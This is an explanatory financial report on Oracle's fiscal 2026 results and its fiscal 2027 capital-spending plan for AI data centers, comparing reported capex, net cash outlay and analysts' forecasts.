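# Oracle's June 2026 results and capital-spending plan

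## What was Oracle building, and what had it told investors before June 2026?

Oracle is an American technology company based in Austin, Texas. It became known for its database software and now also builds and runs data centers for artificial intelligence. On 10 June 2026 it reported record results for the year to 31 May and forecast another large rise in spending on those data centers, and its shares fell the next day.

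Oracle was founded in 1977. According to Morningstar's company profile, *Oracle Corp*, it pioneered the first commercial relational database (one that keeps records in linked tables) to use SQL, now the common language for querying such systems. Large companies still use the database to process high volumes of transactions. Co-founder Larry Ellison was chief executive for more than three decades until 2014, and is still chair and chief technology officer.

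### The lines of business

Oracle divides its revenue into five lines. The figures below cover the year to 31 May 2026 and come from CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings*. Each share is of the $67.4 billion total.

| Line | What customers buy | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Licenses for databases and applications, plus support contracts | $24.5 billion | 36% |
| Cloud infrastructure (OCI) | Rented computing power, storage, networks and databases, including chips for AI | $18.1 billion | 27% |
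| Cloud applications | Subscriptions to programs for accounting, personnel, supply chains and hospitals | $15.9 billion | 24% |
| Services | Consulting and technical help | $5.7 billion | 8% |
| Hardware | Servers, storage and support for them | $3.1 billion | 5% |

Software is Oracle's older core business, and its revenue is dependable. Almost every customer who buys a license also buys support, and almost all of them renew it, according to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that US companies file with the securities regulator. But software revenue has stopped growing, partly because Oracle is moving those customers to its cloud. The two kinds of cloud revenue together rose from 37% of total revenue in the year to May 2024 to 51% two years later.

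Infrastructure has overtaken applications in Oracle's cloud business, rising from 35% of cloud revenue in the year to May 2024 to 53% in the year to May 2026. Over the same period, its share of Oracle's total revenue roughly doubled, from 13% to 27%. Some of this revenue comes from ordinary business computing. Oracle also runs its database inside Amazon, Microsoft and Google data centers for customers who keep their other systems there. The fastest large-scale growth has come from renting out GPUs, the chips on which most AI models are trained and run. In the three months to November 2025, GPU revenue grew 177% from a year earlier, while cloud infrastructure revenue as a whole grew 66%, according to Oracle's figures in AllMind's transcript, *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*.

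The customers for those chips include OpenAI, xAI and Meta. Safra Catz, then chief executive, said in September 2025 that all three had signed large cloud contracts, according to AlphaStreet's *Oracle Corporation (ORCL) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). On the same call, Ellison spoke of data centers on the scale of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of electrical power.

Data centers are a different kind of business from software because someone has to pay for the chips in each one before it earns anything. Oracle can copy a database program at little cost once it has written it. In December 2025, Deutsche Bank analyst Brad Zelnick told Oracle's managers that the company had never been in a business that needed so much capital, and asked how much money they would need to raise.

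Doug Kehring, then Oracle's principal financial officer, explained on the December call that the company leases the land, buildings and power for its data centers, and starts paying only when the finished site is handed over. Oracle buys the equipment, but does so late in construction so that little time passes between paying for a chip and earning revenue from it. Its capital spending figures therefore leave out most of the cost of the sites, which it pays later as rent.

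### The people in charge

On 22 September 2025, while its spending was climbing, Oracle promoted Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia to joint chief executives, and Catz became executive vice chair of the board. Magouyrk had joined from Amazon's cloud business in 2014 as a founding member of Oracle's cloud engineering team, according to Oracle (2025), and had risen to run OCI. Sicilia had been president of Oracle Industries, which makes software for specific industries, according to Fortune (2025).

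Catz had also been the principal financial officer. Kehring then held that job until 6 April 2026, when Oracle appointed Hilary Maxson as chief financial officer, reporting to Magouyrk (Bloomberg Government, *Oracle Taps New CFO to Navigate Data Center Building Spree*, 2026). Maxson had held the same post at Schneider Electric, a French maker of energy-management equipment. Three people presented Oracle's spending forecasts within nine months: Catz in September, Kehring in December and March, and Maxson in June, with her first results at the company.

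### How to read the figures

Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May. Fiscal 2026 ended on 31 May 2026, and fiscal 2027 runs to 31 May 2027.

Capital expenditures, or capex, are the cash a company spends on long-lived assets, in Oracle's case mostly servers, chips and other data-center equipment. Free cash flow is the cash from operations minus capex. In the three months to November 2025, Oracle's operations brought in $2.1 billion and it spent $12 billion on capex, so free cash flow was about minus $10 billion. Profit can still look healthy in the same quarter, because accountants spread a server's cost over the years it is used, while free cash flow counts the full payment when it is made.

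Remaining performance obligations (RPO), or backlog, are revenue that Oracle has under signed contracts but has not yet recognized, generally because it still has to deliver the service. At the end of February 2026, the backlog was $553 billion, about eight times the revenue Oracle expected for the full fiscal year.

In its March 2026 results release, Oracle (2026) attributed most of that quarter's $29 billion rise in backlog to large AI contracts that used either customer prepayments or bring-your-own-hardware terms. With a prepayment, the customer pays in advance so that Oracle can buy the hardware for the contract. Under bring-your-own-hardware terms, the customer buys the chips, and Oracle installs and runs them. Oracle's capex includes chips it buys with prepayments but not chips that customers buy and own.

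Guidance is a company's own public forecast. In March 2026, for example, Oracle forecast that revenue would grow 19% to 21% in US dollars in the quarter to May. Consensus is the average of analysts' forecasts, and investors judge results against it. *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending* (Ford and King, 2025) reported that Oracle's capex was about $12 billion in the quarter to November 2025, compared with the $8.25 billion analysts had expected.

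Oracle reports profit both under GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules) and on a non-GAAP basis, which leaves out items that management considers unhelpful for judging the business. In the quarter to February 2026 it earned $1.27 a share under GAAP and $1.79 on its non-GAAP measure. The second figure excluded $1.9 billion in pretax costs, of which $1.3 billion was stock-based pay and most of the rest was restructuring costs and the gradual write-down of intangible assets. Non-GAAP profit can still include one-time gains. Oracle's non-GAAP profit of $2.26 a share for the quarter to November 2025 included a pretax gain of $2.7 billion from selling its stake in the chipmaker Ampere.

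### From $21 billion to $50 billion

Oracle's capital spending was $6.9 billion in fiscal 2024, about 13% of revenue. In fiscal 2025 it tripled to $21.2 billion, or 37% of revenue. That was slightly more than its operating cash flow of $20.8 billion, and Fortune (2026) put free cash flow at minus $394 million.

On 9 September 2025 Catz forecast capex of around $35 billion for fiscal 2026, citing a backlog that had grown by $317 billion in three months to $455 billion. Oracle kept that forecast for one quarter. By the end of November it had already spent about $20.5 billion, with six months of the fiscal year left.

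On 10 December Kehring raised the capital-spending forecast for fiscal 2026 by about $15 billion, to roughly $50 billion, or about three-quarters of the year's expected revenue. He said Oracle had added another $68 billion to its backlog and would soon have data-center capacity for most of the new contracts. He expected them to add $4 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027, but left the fiscal 2026 revenue forecast at $67 billion. Investors could therefore expect higher spending in fiscal 2026 but no additional revenue until fiscal 2027, and the shares fell 11% on 11 December.

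In its March 2026 results, Oracle kept its capital-spending forecast at $50 billion. This forecast is separate from the plan it announced in February to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity during calendar 2026. Gerut (2026) reported in *Oracle blows investors away with 22% ‘hyper growth’* that free cash flow over the previous twelve months had by then reached minus $24.7 billion.

### Reported or net?

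In June 2026 Oracle began publishing a second measure of its spending, net cash outlay, which is reported capex minus customer prepayments and short-term financing flows with manufacturers. The earlier $50 billion forecast could in principle have referred to either reported capex or net cash outlay.

It almost certainly meant reported capex. According to Moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*, Maxson told analysts that the net measure was new that quarter, so Oracle had not published it when Catz and Kehring made their forecasts. On their calls, both calculated free cash flow by subtracting all reported capex, and in March Oracle called the $50 billion simply "capital expenditures". Kehring also spoke that month of "uncoupling" capex from the capital that Oracle itself would need, which makes sense only if capex includes what customers pay for.

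The Next Web also read the number as a forecast of reported capex, which came to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, nearly $6 billion over the forecast. Oracle's net cash outlay for the year was $48 billion, so it stayed within the forecast if the number was a net figure. Oracle did not define the number when it gave it in March, and the case for reading it as reported capex depends on how its managers used the word.

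### The targets for 2030

On 16 October 2025, at its annual meeting for financial analysts, Oracle presented the forecasts that were supposed to justify the spending. Kehring (2025), in *Financial Outlook*, projected revenue and non-GAAP earnings per share for each year to fiscal 2030, and Oracle (2025) gave a matching plan for cloud infrastructure in the slides for Magouyrk's presentation.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Cloud infrastructure revenue | Non-GAAP earnings per share |
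|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | $57 billion | $10 billion | $6.03 |
| 2026 | $67 billion | $18 billion | $6.85 |
| 2027 | $85 billion | $34 billion | $8.00 |
| 2028 | $130 billion | $77 billion | $10.65 |
| 2029 | $185 billion | $129 billion | $16.00 |
| 2030 | $225 billion | $166 billion | $21.00 |

The targets require growth of 31% a year in revenue and 28% a year in earnings per share over the five years, and Maxson reconfirmed both rates in June 2026. The targets had risen quickly. A year earlier, Oracle had been aiming for more than $104 billion of revenue in fiscal 2029, against $185 billion in the new plan. Its goal for cloud infrastructure in fiscal 2030 had been $144 billion as recently as September. Analysts' average estimate for earnings was still lower than Oracle's target, at $18.92 a share against $21 (Nellis and Varghese, 2025, *Oracle expects cloud sales of $166 billion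 by 2030 as business expands*).

Under Oracle's plan, cloud infrastructure would provide $156 billion of the $168 billion increase in yearly revenue, while everything else the company sells would grow by less than 5% a year. Earnings per share would rise by about 17% in fiscal 2027, far below the five-year average, and more than two-thirds of the total increase would come in fiscal 2029 and 2030. Investors who bought the shares for these targets would first have to wait through several years of heavy spending.

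In March 2026 Oracle raised its fiscal 2027 revenue target from $85 billion to $90 billion. Kehring had already announced $4 billion of that increase in December.

Oracle gave no capex figure with the new target. Asked about fiscal 2027 on the March call, Kehring said Oracle would discuss it at the end of the fiscal year. Magouyrk said on the same call that prepayments and customers' own hardware would let the company keep expanding without negative cash flow. Free cash flow was already far below zero, so he could only have meant new contracts. Oracle made a narrower claim in its release that day, saying it did not expect to raise additional funds for the large AI contracts it had just signed. It still had to pay for the equipment for the rest of its backlog, and investors did not learn until June how much of that spending would fall in fiscal 2027.

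## How strong were the results?

In the quarter to May 2026, Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue almost doubled, while its other businesses together grew about 4%. Profit beat analysts' forecasts even without one-time gains, but by about half as much as the headline figure did. Operating cash flow rose 54% over the year, but more than a third of the increase came from customers' advance payments.

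### Results against forecasts

The results below come from Oracle's release of 10 June. Most of the quarterly forecasts come from SiliconANGLE's *Oracle’s AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (2026). The full-year forecasts are averages from the data company Visible Alpha, published in Kamboj's *Oracle 2026 revenue seen rising 17% on Cloud surge* (2026).

| Period | Measure | Result | Change from a year earlier | Analysts' forecast |
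|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Total revenue | $19.18 billion | up 21% | $19.10 billion |
| Quarter | Cloud infrastructure | $5.79 billion | up 93% | about $5.72 billion |
| Quarter | Cloud applications | $4.13 billion | up 10% | – |
| Quarter | All cloud | $9.91 billion | up 47% | $9.97 billion to $9.99 billion |
| Quarter | Software | $6.82 billion | down 2% | $6.93 billion |
| Quarter | Non-GAAP earnings per share | $2.11 | up 24% | $1.96 |
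| Quarter | The same, without one-time gains | $2.03 | up 20% | $1.96 |
| Year | Total revenue | $67.4 billion | up 17% | $67.3 billion |
| Year | Cloud infrastructure | $18.1 billion | up 77% | $18.0 billion |
| Year | Cloud applications | $15.9 billion | up 11% | $15.9 billion |
| Year | All cloud | $34.0 billion | up 39% | $34.1 billion |
| Year | Software | $24.5 billion | down 1% | – |
| Year | Non-GAAP earnings per share | $7.63 | up 27% | – |
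| Year | The same, without one-time gains | $6.83 | up 13% | – |

Quarterly revenue was only about $80 million, or less than half a percent, above the consensus. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle beats fourth-quarter revenue estimates amid AI spending worries* (2026) called it a narrow beat. Revenue growth was near the top of the 19% to 21% range that Oracle had forecast in March. In dollars, growth slowed slightly from 22% in the previous quarter because of exchange rates. At constant exchange rates, it rose from 18% to 20%.

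Oracle's cloud infrastructure business grew 93%, slightly more than the 91% analysts had forecast, according to 金融界's *AI大单也撑不住市场信心！甲骨文资本开支“脱缰”，股价盘后大跌逾10%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Growth had sped up every quarter of the year, from 55% to 68%, 84% and then 93%.

Total cloud revenue, however, was $60 million to $80 million below forecast, a shortfall of less than 1%. SiliconANGLE put the consensus at $9.97 billion, and Ramesh (2026), in *Oracle stock tumbles despite beating financial expectations*, put it at $9.99 billion. The shortfall is too small to matter much, since the forecasts themselves are slightly inconsistent. Visible Alpha's average full-year forecasts for infrastructure and applications add up to $33.9 billion, while its average for all cloud revenue was $34.1 billion. Oracle's actual full-year figure fell between the two.

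If infrastructure beat its forecast and total cloud revenue missed, applications probably disappointed. Their growth slowed from 13% in the previous quarter to 10%. At constant exchange rates it slowed from 11% to 9%, so currency changes explain only part of the slowdown.

Software revenue also appears to have missed its forecast. SiliconANGLE reported $6.93 billion against a forecast of $6.82 billion, but Oracle's income statement lists $6.82 billion as the actual result. SiliconANGLE almost certainly swapped the two numbers, in which case Oracle fell about 1.5% short.

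Analysts disagreed about how good the quarter was. Constellation Research's *Oracle delivers strong Q4, but AI infrastructure kills free cash flow* (2026) called it strong, Morningstar called it "in-line", and Citigroup called it mixed, according to Ramesh. For revenue, Morningstar's description fits best, because Oracle grew fast, as analysts had expected.

### One business supplied most of the growth

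Oracle's quarterly revenue rose by $3.3 billion from a year earlier, and cloud infrastructure accounted for $2.8 billion of that, or 85%. Revenue from everything else rose from $12.9 billion to $13.4 billion. Cloud applications added about $380 million, services $175 million and hardware $74 million, while software revenue fell by $144 million.

Software revenue fell because revenue from new licenses dropped 6% to $1.9 billion. Oracle records the whole price of a license when it delivers the software, so a few large deals can move the quarterly figure. Revenue from support contracts, which make up almost three-quarters of software revenue, was flat at $4.9 billion. Some software customers are moving to Oracle's cloud, so part of the growth in cloud revenue replaces software revenue. Oracle does not publish the amount.

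Growth was just as uneven by region. Revenue in the Americas rose 29%, which accounted for 90% of the company's total increase. Revenue rose 2% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 12% in Asia Pacific.

Some of Oracle's older business is growing quickly in the cloud. Oracle said revenue from the database it runs in other companies' clouds rose 404% and called this its fastest-growing business ever. It gave no dollar figure in the release, and a small business can grow by 404% without adding much to a company of Oracle's size.

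### Earnings without the one-time gains

Oracle's non-GAAP earnings of $2.11 a share were 15 cents above the consensus. Eight cents of the earnings came from what Oracle called one-time investment gains. Without those gains, earnings would have been $2.03 a share, still seven cents, or almost 4%, above the consensus.

Oracle named two sources of such gains in fiscal 2026: the sale of its stake in Ampere, and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) in Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell maker. It had recorded the Ampere gain in the quarter to November 2025, so the May quarter's gain presumably came from Bloom Energy.

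Investment gains mattered much more for the full year, when they added 80 cents a share. Non-GAAP earnings per share grew 27% with the gains and 13% without them, or 11% at constant exchange rates. Revenue grew 17%, so without the gains, earnings per share grew more slowly than sales. Earnings without the gains were $6.83 a share, two cents below the $6.85 Oracle had projected in October 2025, assuming that projection excluded investment gains. Oracle put the 27% growth in its headline bullet points but disclosed the figures without the gains in a footnote.

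Non-GAAP operating income, which leaves out investment gains, interest and tax, rose 22% in the quarter and 16% over the year. The underlying business was therefore more profitable than a year earlier, and its profit grew faster toward the end of the year.

Even the $2.03 includes some income from outside Oracle's operations. Under GAAP, pretax profit rose by $1.2 billion in the quarter. Higher operating income added $1.0 billion, while higher interest costs on Oracle's growing debt subtracted $460 million. The rest of the increase came from non-operating income, which rose from $20 million to $675 million.

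The one-time gain of eight cents a share, roughly $290 million before tax, explains only part of that $675 million. About $380 million is other non-operating income that Oracle did not exclude from its adjusted earnings. Interest on its cash is a likely source, because the company held $31 billion at the end of May, up from $11 billion a year earlier. If so, the income is real, but it will shrink as Oracle spends the cash on data centers.

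Non-GAAP net income rose 28% in the quarter, but earnings per share rose only 24%, because Oracle paid $81 million in dividends on newly issued preferred stock and had about 2% more shares outstanding.

### Higher cloud costs, lower sales costs

Total operating costs under GAAP rose 21%, the same rate as revenue, so Oracle kept 32% of its revenue as operating income in both years. Individual costs moved in very different directions.

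| Operating cost | Quarter to May 2025 | Quarter to May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | $3.34 billion | $5.22 billion | up 56% |
| Research and development | $2.65 billion | $2.61 billion | down 2% |
| Sales and marketing | $2.31 billion | $2.07 billion | down 10% |
| Services | $1.15 billion | $1.16 billion | up 1% |
| Restructuring and other | $0.08 billion | $0.82 billion | up 899% |
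| General and administrative | $0.47 billion | $0.44 billion | down 5% |
| Amortization of intangible assets | $0.54 billion | $0.43 billion | down 21% |
| Hardware | $0.25 billion | $0.29 billion | up 16% |
| Total | $10.79 billion | $13.05 billion | up 21% |

Revenue from cloud and software rose by $3.0 billion, while the cost of providing cloud services and software support rose by $1.9 billion. These costs therefore took up about 62 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, compared with an average of 24 cents per dollar a year earlier. The change reflects Oracle's shift from selling software to renting out equipment, and the company expects its gross margin to fall further in fiscal 2027.

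Oracle says in its annual report that most of this business's costs are fixed in the short term. It pays rent on an open data center and depreciates the servers whether or not customers are using all of them yet. Its total depreciation almost doubled over the year, from $3.9 billion to $7.6 billion.

Sales and marketing, research and development, and administration together cost $302 million less than in the same quarter of 2025, which offset only about a sixth of the rise in cloud and software costs. The $113 million fall in amortization came from the write-down schedule of assets Oracle acquired earlier, not from spending less on running the business.

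The savings were still large enough to affect the earnings beat. Non-GAAP sales and marketing costs fell by $223 million, accounting for about three percentage points of the 22% growth in operating income. After tax, the saving was worth about six cents a share. If those costs had stayed at the previous year's level, Oracle would have earned about $1.97 a share excluding the investment gain, almost exactly the consensus of $1.96. Analysts may have expected some of the saving, but probably not all of it, since about three-quarters of the full year's reduction came in the final quarter.

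Oracle made these savings partly by cutting jobs. It had 141,000 employees at the end of May 2026, about 21,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to GDN Online's *Oracle workforce shrinks by about 21,000 employees amid AI adoption*. In its annual report, Oracle attributed the cuts to causes including its own use of AI, changes in strategy and products, and poor performance, according to Verdict's *Oracle slashes 21000 jobs*.

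In March, Oracle said that AI coding tools let it build more software with fewer people. Its development costs show little sign of this yet. They rose 4% over the year and fell only 2% in the last quarter. Most of the savings came from sales and marketing.

Non-GAAP earnings include the savings from a smaller payroll but exclude the cost of the cuts. Restructuring and related charges, which cover severance, other exit costs and some asset write-downs, were $823 million in the quarter and $1.8 billion in the year. If these charges were counted as an ordinary cost in both years, non-GAAP earnings per share without the investment gain would have grown about 8% in the quarter instead of 20%.

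That calculation is too harsh as a measure of the year ahead, because Oracle pays severance once and saves the salary for as long as the job stays unfilled. But restructuring isn't a one-time expense for Oracle, which also recorded a $374 million charge for it in fiscal 2025. A reasonable estimate of underlying earnings growth in the quarter is 8% to 20%, and probably closer to 20% if the savings last.

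### Cash flow and customer prepayments

Oracle's operations brought in a record $32.0 billion of cash in fiscal 2026, up 54% from $20.8 billion in fiscal 2025. The 2026 total included $4.6 billion of customer prepayments for equipment, while the 2025 total included none. Without the prepayments, operating cash flow would have been $27.4 billion, up about 32%.

Prepayments count as operating cash flow when they arrive, while the chips that Oracle buys with them count as capital expenditures. A large prepayment therefore improves operating cash flow even if Oracle soon spends all of it on hardware. Accountants also treat these prepayments as partly a loan from the customer, because the customer pays long before receiving the service.

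The 54% is a poor guide to the trend because of when the cash arrived. Operating cash flow grew only 13% in the twelve months to February 2026. In the May quarter, it was $8.5 billion higher than a year earlier, and customer prepayments made up more than half of that increase. To repeat such a quarter, Oracle would need more customers to pay in advance, and the timing of those payments depends on when it signs contracts and orders hardware.

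The 32% figure excludes the investment gains, because Oracle subtracts them when it calculates operating cash flow. But the calculation also adds back depreciation, which rose by $3.8 billion, and leaves out the purchase price of equipment. A company can therefore raise its operating cash flow by buying more equipment and renting it out. After capital expenditures, Oracle's free cash flow for the year was minus $23.7 billion.

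### The forecasts for fiscal 2027

Oracle forecast revenue of about $19.0 billion to $19.3 billion for the quarter to August 2026, which would be growth of 27% to 29%. That was roughly in line with analysts' consensus of $19.06 billion. Its earnings forecast of $1.72 to $1.76 a share was above the consensus of $1.68.

The revenue forecast was about the same as the result for the quarter that had just ended, but Oracle sells more software licenses in the last quarter of its fiscal year than in the first, so a flat forecast does not mean that growth was stalling. Oracle expected cloud revenue to grow 58% to 64% from a year earlier, which implies at least $11.4 billion. That would be an increase of more than $1.4 billion from the May quarter, when cloud revenue rose $1.0 billion from the quarter before.

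Oracle kept its fiscal 2027 revenue forecast at $90 billion, even though its backlog had grown by $85 billion in a quarter, to $638 billion. The revenue forecast was above the $88.9 billion that analysts expected. Oracle raised its forecast for non-GAAP earnings by less than 1%, from $8.00 a share in its October plan to $8.05, compared with a consensus of $8.01.

The $90 billion annual forecast depends on growth speeding up. If first-quarter revenue is in the middle of Oracle's range, revenue must grow about 35% over the other three quarters to reach it. Maxson expected revenue and earnings to accelerate in the second half of the fiscal year as new data centers opened, according to MarketBeat's *Oracle Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), a machine-written summary of the call. Construction delays could therefore threaten the forecast even if demand stayed high.

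Oracle described the $8.05 as growth of 18%, measured from the $6.83 it earned without one-time gains. The increase from the reported $7.63 is 5.5%. The 18% is the fairer comparison, but it is only about half the 34% growth that Oracle forecast for revenue. The case for calling the results strong rests mainly on cloud infrastructure sales. Earnings were good but less impressive than the headline figures, and Oracle expected them to keep growing more slowly than revenue.

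## How much does Oracle plan to spend, and why do the published figures differ?

Oracle planned $90 billion to $95 billion of capital expenditures in fiscal 2027, up from $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026. It expected customers' advance payments and short-term cash from its manufacturers to cover $20 billion to $25 billion of that, leaving about $70 billion for Oracle to fund. The published figures differ because some news reports gave the total and others gave only the part Oracle would fund.

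### From reported capex to net cash outlay

The smaller figure is the net cash outlay. Oracle calculates it in a table in its June 2026 results release by subtracting two items from reported capex. The last column below does the same for the forecast.

| In billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capex | 21.215 | 55.663 | 90 to 95 |
| Minus short-term financing flows with manufacturers | 1.422 | 3.345 | 20 to 25 for both deductions together |
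| Minus customer prepayments | 0 | 4.592 | (included above) |
| Net cash outlay | 19.793 | 47.726 | about 70 |

The manufacturer flows come from how Oracle has its servers built. Outside companies make most of its cloud equipment, and Oracle sometimes buys the components and supplies them to the manufacturer. Under some of these arrangements, cash moves in both directions, and Oracle records part of it as financing. Presumably the manufacturer pays Oracle for the components before Oracle pays for the finished servers, so in between Oracle holds cash that it will have to pay back.

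The other deduction covers only customer prepayments with what accountants call a significant financing component. According to Oracle's annual report, the company makes no financing adjustment when a customer pays a year or less before receiving the service, so the deduction covers money paid more than a year before the service.

Chief financial officer Hilary Maxson gave a single range for both deductions in fiscal 2027, so investors could not calculate the share of each in June. In fiscal 2026, customers accounted for 58% of the total and manufacturers for the rest. The customers' share will probably be higher in fiscal 2027 if the prepayments grow as Oracle expects.

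The growth rate also depends on the measure. Reported capex would rise 62% to 71% in fiscal 2027, and net cash outlay would rise about 47%. The $70 billion forecast is a net figure, so comparing it with fiscal 2026's reported capex of $55.7 billion, a gross figure, understates the increase at 26%.

### Why the reports disagreed

Oracle included its fiscal 2026 capex forecast in the text of its March results release. The text of the June release had no capex forecast for fiscal 2027, and investors heard that forecast on the conference call.

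In her prepared remarks, Maxson forecast a net cash outlay of around $70 billion. She went on to say that reported capex would be higher by $20 billion to $25 billion, the amount of customer prepayments and timing impacts, which only makes sense if the $70 billion leaves them out. But she had also said that the $70 billion "includes" them, which taken alone would mean that Oracle had to fund only $45 billion to $50 billion itself. The word "includes" is unlikely to be a transcription error, because it appears in both Moomoo's transcript and a separate one, *Oracle Q4 FY26 Earnings Call* (2026).

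At the end of the call, Kirk Materne, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked Maxson to clarify. She answered that the $70 billion excluded the $20 billion to $25 billion, and that the two together made up reported capex. Three months later, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Maxson forecast $90 billion to $95 billion of capex for the year, with "not more than $70 billion" on the net measure.

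Reuters' *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026) led with capital spending of up to $95 billion, while The Next Web led with $70 billion and explained that the reported figure would be higher.

Their descriptions of the difference were also slightly inaccurate. Reuters wrote that Oracle expected customers to repay up to $25 billion, which suggests that Oracle would spend the money first and be repaid later. Maxson had said that Oracle collects the money up front in these contracts. The Next Web attributed the gap to "prepayments for components", which a reader could take to mean payments by Oracle to its suppliers. Neither report separated the customers' money from the manufacturer flows.

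### The overshoot in fiscal 2026

Oracle's capex for fiscal 2026 was 11% above the $50 billion it had forecast in December and March, and 59% above the $35 billion it had forecast in September 2025. Its net cash outlay was about 5% below $50 billion, but the $50 billion forecast almost certainly referred to reported capex. Oracle does say in its June release that management uses net cash outlay when forecasting capex, but it did not say in March that its forecast was based on that measure.

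The excess came in the last three months of the year. Oracle's tables give running totals for the latest four quarters, which can be used to calculate the figure for each quarter. The quarterly figures agree with the $8.5 billion and roughly $12 billion that Fortune (2025) gave for the first two quarters and the $16.5 billion that Axios' *Oracle's data center spending worries investors* (2026) gave for the last. Small differences in the table are due to rounding.

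| Quarter ending | Reported capex | Manufacturer flows | Customer prepayments | Net cash outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $8.5 billion | $2.0 billion | 0 | $6.5 billion |
| November 2025 | $12.0 billion | –$0.8 billion | 0 | $12.8 billion |
| February 2026 | $18.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 0 | $17.2 billion |
| May 2026 | $16.5 billion | $0.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $11.2 billion |

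Oracle had spent $39.2 billion by the end of February, so when it repeated its $50 billion forecast on 10 March, it had $10.8 billion left for the quarter that had just begun. Staying within that would have meant cutting its quarterly spending by 42%. Analysts accepted the forecast, and the investment newsletter Stock Market Nerd put their estimate for the quarter at $11.2 billion. Oracle spent $16.5 billion, about 50% more than its forecast implied.

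Spending fell only 11% from the February quarter, surprising investors who had expected a pause after a very heavy winter. The new level was $16 billion to $19 billion a quarter, and the next year's plan required an average of $22.5 billion to almost $24 billion a quarter.

### Timing or component prices?

John DiFucci, an analyst at Guggenheim Securities, raised the overshoot in the first question on the June call. He noted that components, particularly memory, had become much more expensive. Joint chief executive Clay Magouyrk replied that any increase in the quarter's capital spending was "largely around timing" and did not come from component prices. He said part of his job was to find ways to spend the money sooner so that revenue would start sooner.

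"Timing" here means when Oracle buys its equipment. On the call, Maxson also used the word for the manufacturer flows, which do not affect reported capex.

Several facts support Magouyrk. Oracle expected to hand over almost a gigawatt of capacity to customers in the quarter to August 2026, compared with just over 1.2 gigawatts in the whole of fiscal 2026, and it has to buy servers before it can hand them over. Its annual report also lists $40.0 billion of construction in progress at the end of May, up from $16.5 billion a year earlier. Oracle says this is mainly servers, networking equipment and building work for data centers not yet in use. Buying ahead of a large delivery would produce a balance like that, although the year-end figure doesn't show how much of the equipment arrived in the final quarter.

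The customer prepayments may explain more of the overshoot than Magouyrk's answer did. All $4.6 billion arrived in the May quarter, and the overshoot was $5.7 billion. Oracle has not said that it spent the money on chips as soon as it received it, but if it did, prepaid hardware accounts for up to four-fifths of the overshoot. The quarter's cash flow is consistent with this. Stock Market Nerd reported free cash flow of minus $1.9 billion, better than the minus $3.5 billion analysts had expected, even though capex was more than $5 billion above their estimate.

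The claim about prices is harder to check. Magouyrk agreed in the same answer that memory, solid-state drives and hard drives had all become more expensive. He said Oracle offers fixed prices only when it knows its costs, for example because it has locked in component prices. Otherwise, the customer's price changes with Oracle's costs. This protects Oracle's profit margin but does little to limit capex, because Oracle still pays the higher price when it buys the equipment and recovers the money over the life of the contract.

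Oracle does not publish how much of its capex growth comes from buying more equipment and how much from paying higher prices. The annual report attributes the year's increase primarily to data center expansion. Magouyrk's explanation for the overshoot is plausible, because locked-in prices could well have covered a single quarter's purchases. It applies less well to fiscal 2027, when Oracle will buy far more equipment and more of its price agreements will presumably have expired.

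If the timing explanation is right, the purchases Oracle moved forward into May should reduce its spending in the following months by the same amount. But Oracle declined in March to give a figure for fiscal 2027, so no one outside the company can tell whether the $90 billion to $95 billion was lower than it would otherwise have been.

### How far the plan exceeded expectations

Before the results, analysts expected fiscal 2027 capex of $67.66 billion, according to LSEG data published by Reuters. Stock Market Nerd put the estimate at about $65 billion. Oracle had not yet introduced its net measure, so these were most likely forecasts of reported capex.

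On that basis, the plan was $22 billion to $27 billion, or 33% to 40%, above the LSEG consensus. The excess alone was larger than Oracle's capex in fiscal 2025. The net figure of $70 billion was $2.3 billion, or about 3%, above the consensus.

The first comparison is correct for reported capex, but the second may better reflect what changed for Oracle's finances. The gap between the plan and the consensus nearly equals the $20 billion to $25 billion that Oracle expected customers and manufacturers to cover. Oracle's capex excludes only the chips that customers buy themselves, not those that Oracle buys with prepayments. Some analysts may have assumed that it would exclude all the hardware for Oracle's newest large contracts, after Oracle told investors in March that those contracts would not require it to raise more money.

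If that is what happened, analysts had a fairly good idea of how much Oracle would have to fund but badly underestimated how much equipment it would buy. The only evidence is the match between two numbers, one of which is an average of many forecasts. Those forecasts could have differed by tens of billions of dollars and still produced the same average.

### What the net measure leaves out

Net cash outlay is useful for estimating how much cash Oracle needs for equipment in a given year, because it distinguishes chips that customers have already paid for from chips that Oracle must borrow to buy. Maxson presented the measure as a guide to funding needs, and Oracle published two years of quarterly figures with it, so readers can check the arithmetic.

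The two deductions differ, and neither makes the equipment cheaper. The manufacturer flows are temporary. Since they first appeared in the quarter to May 2025, Oracle has received $4.8 billion more from manufacturers than it has paid them. Whenever that balance shrinks, the flows add to Oracle's net cash outlay instead of reducing it. In the quarter to November 2025, for example, Oracle paid manufacturers $0.8 billion more than it received, so its net cash outlay was higher than its capex.

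Prepayments are more lasting, but they are partly a loan that Oracle repays in computing power. Oracle will not collect that money again when it provides the service, and it records interest at a rate generally in line with its own borrowing costs.

Oracle deducts prepayments when it receives them, even if it hasn't bought the hardware. If a customer pays in May for chips that Oracle buys in August, net cash outlay looks low in the quarter that includes May and high in the one that includes August. This distorts annual totals less than quarterly ones, but a large payment near the end of May could still move billions from one fiscal year to another.

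Subtracting net cash outlay from operating cash flow counts customer prepayments twice, because operating cash flow already includes them. For fiscal 2026, this error gives a shortfall of $15.7 billion instead of $20.3 billion. Free cash flow, which excludes the manufacturer flows, was minus $23.7 billion.

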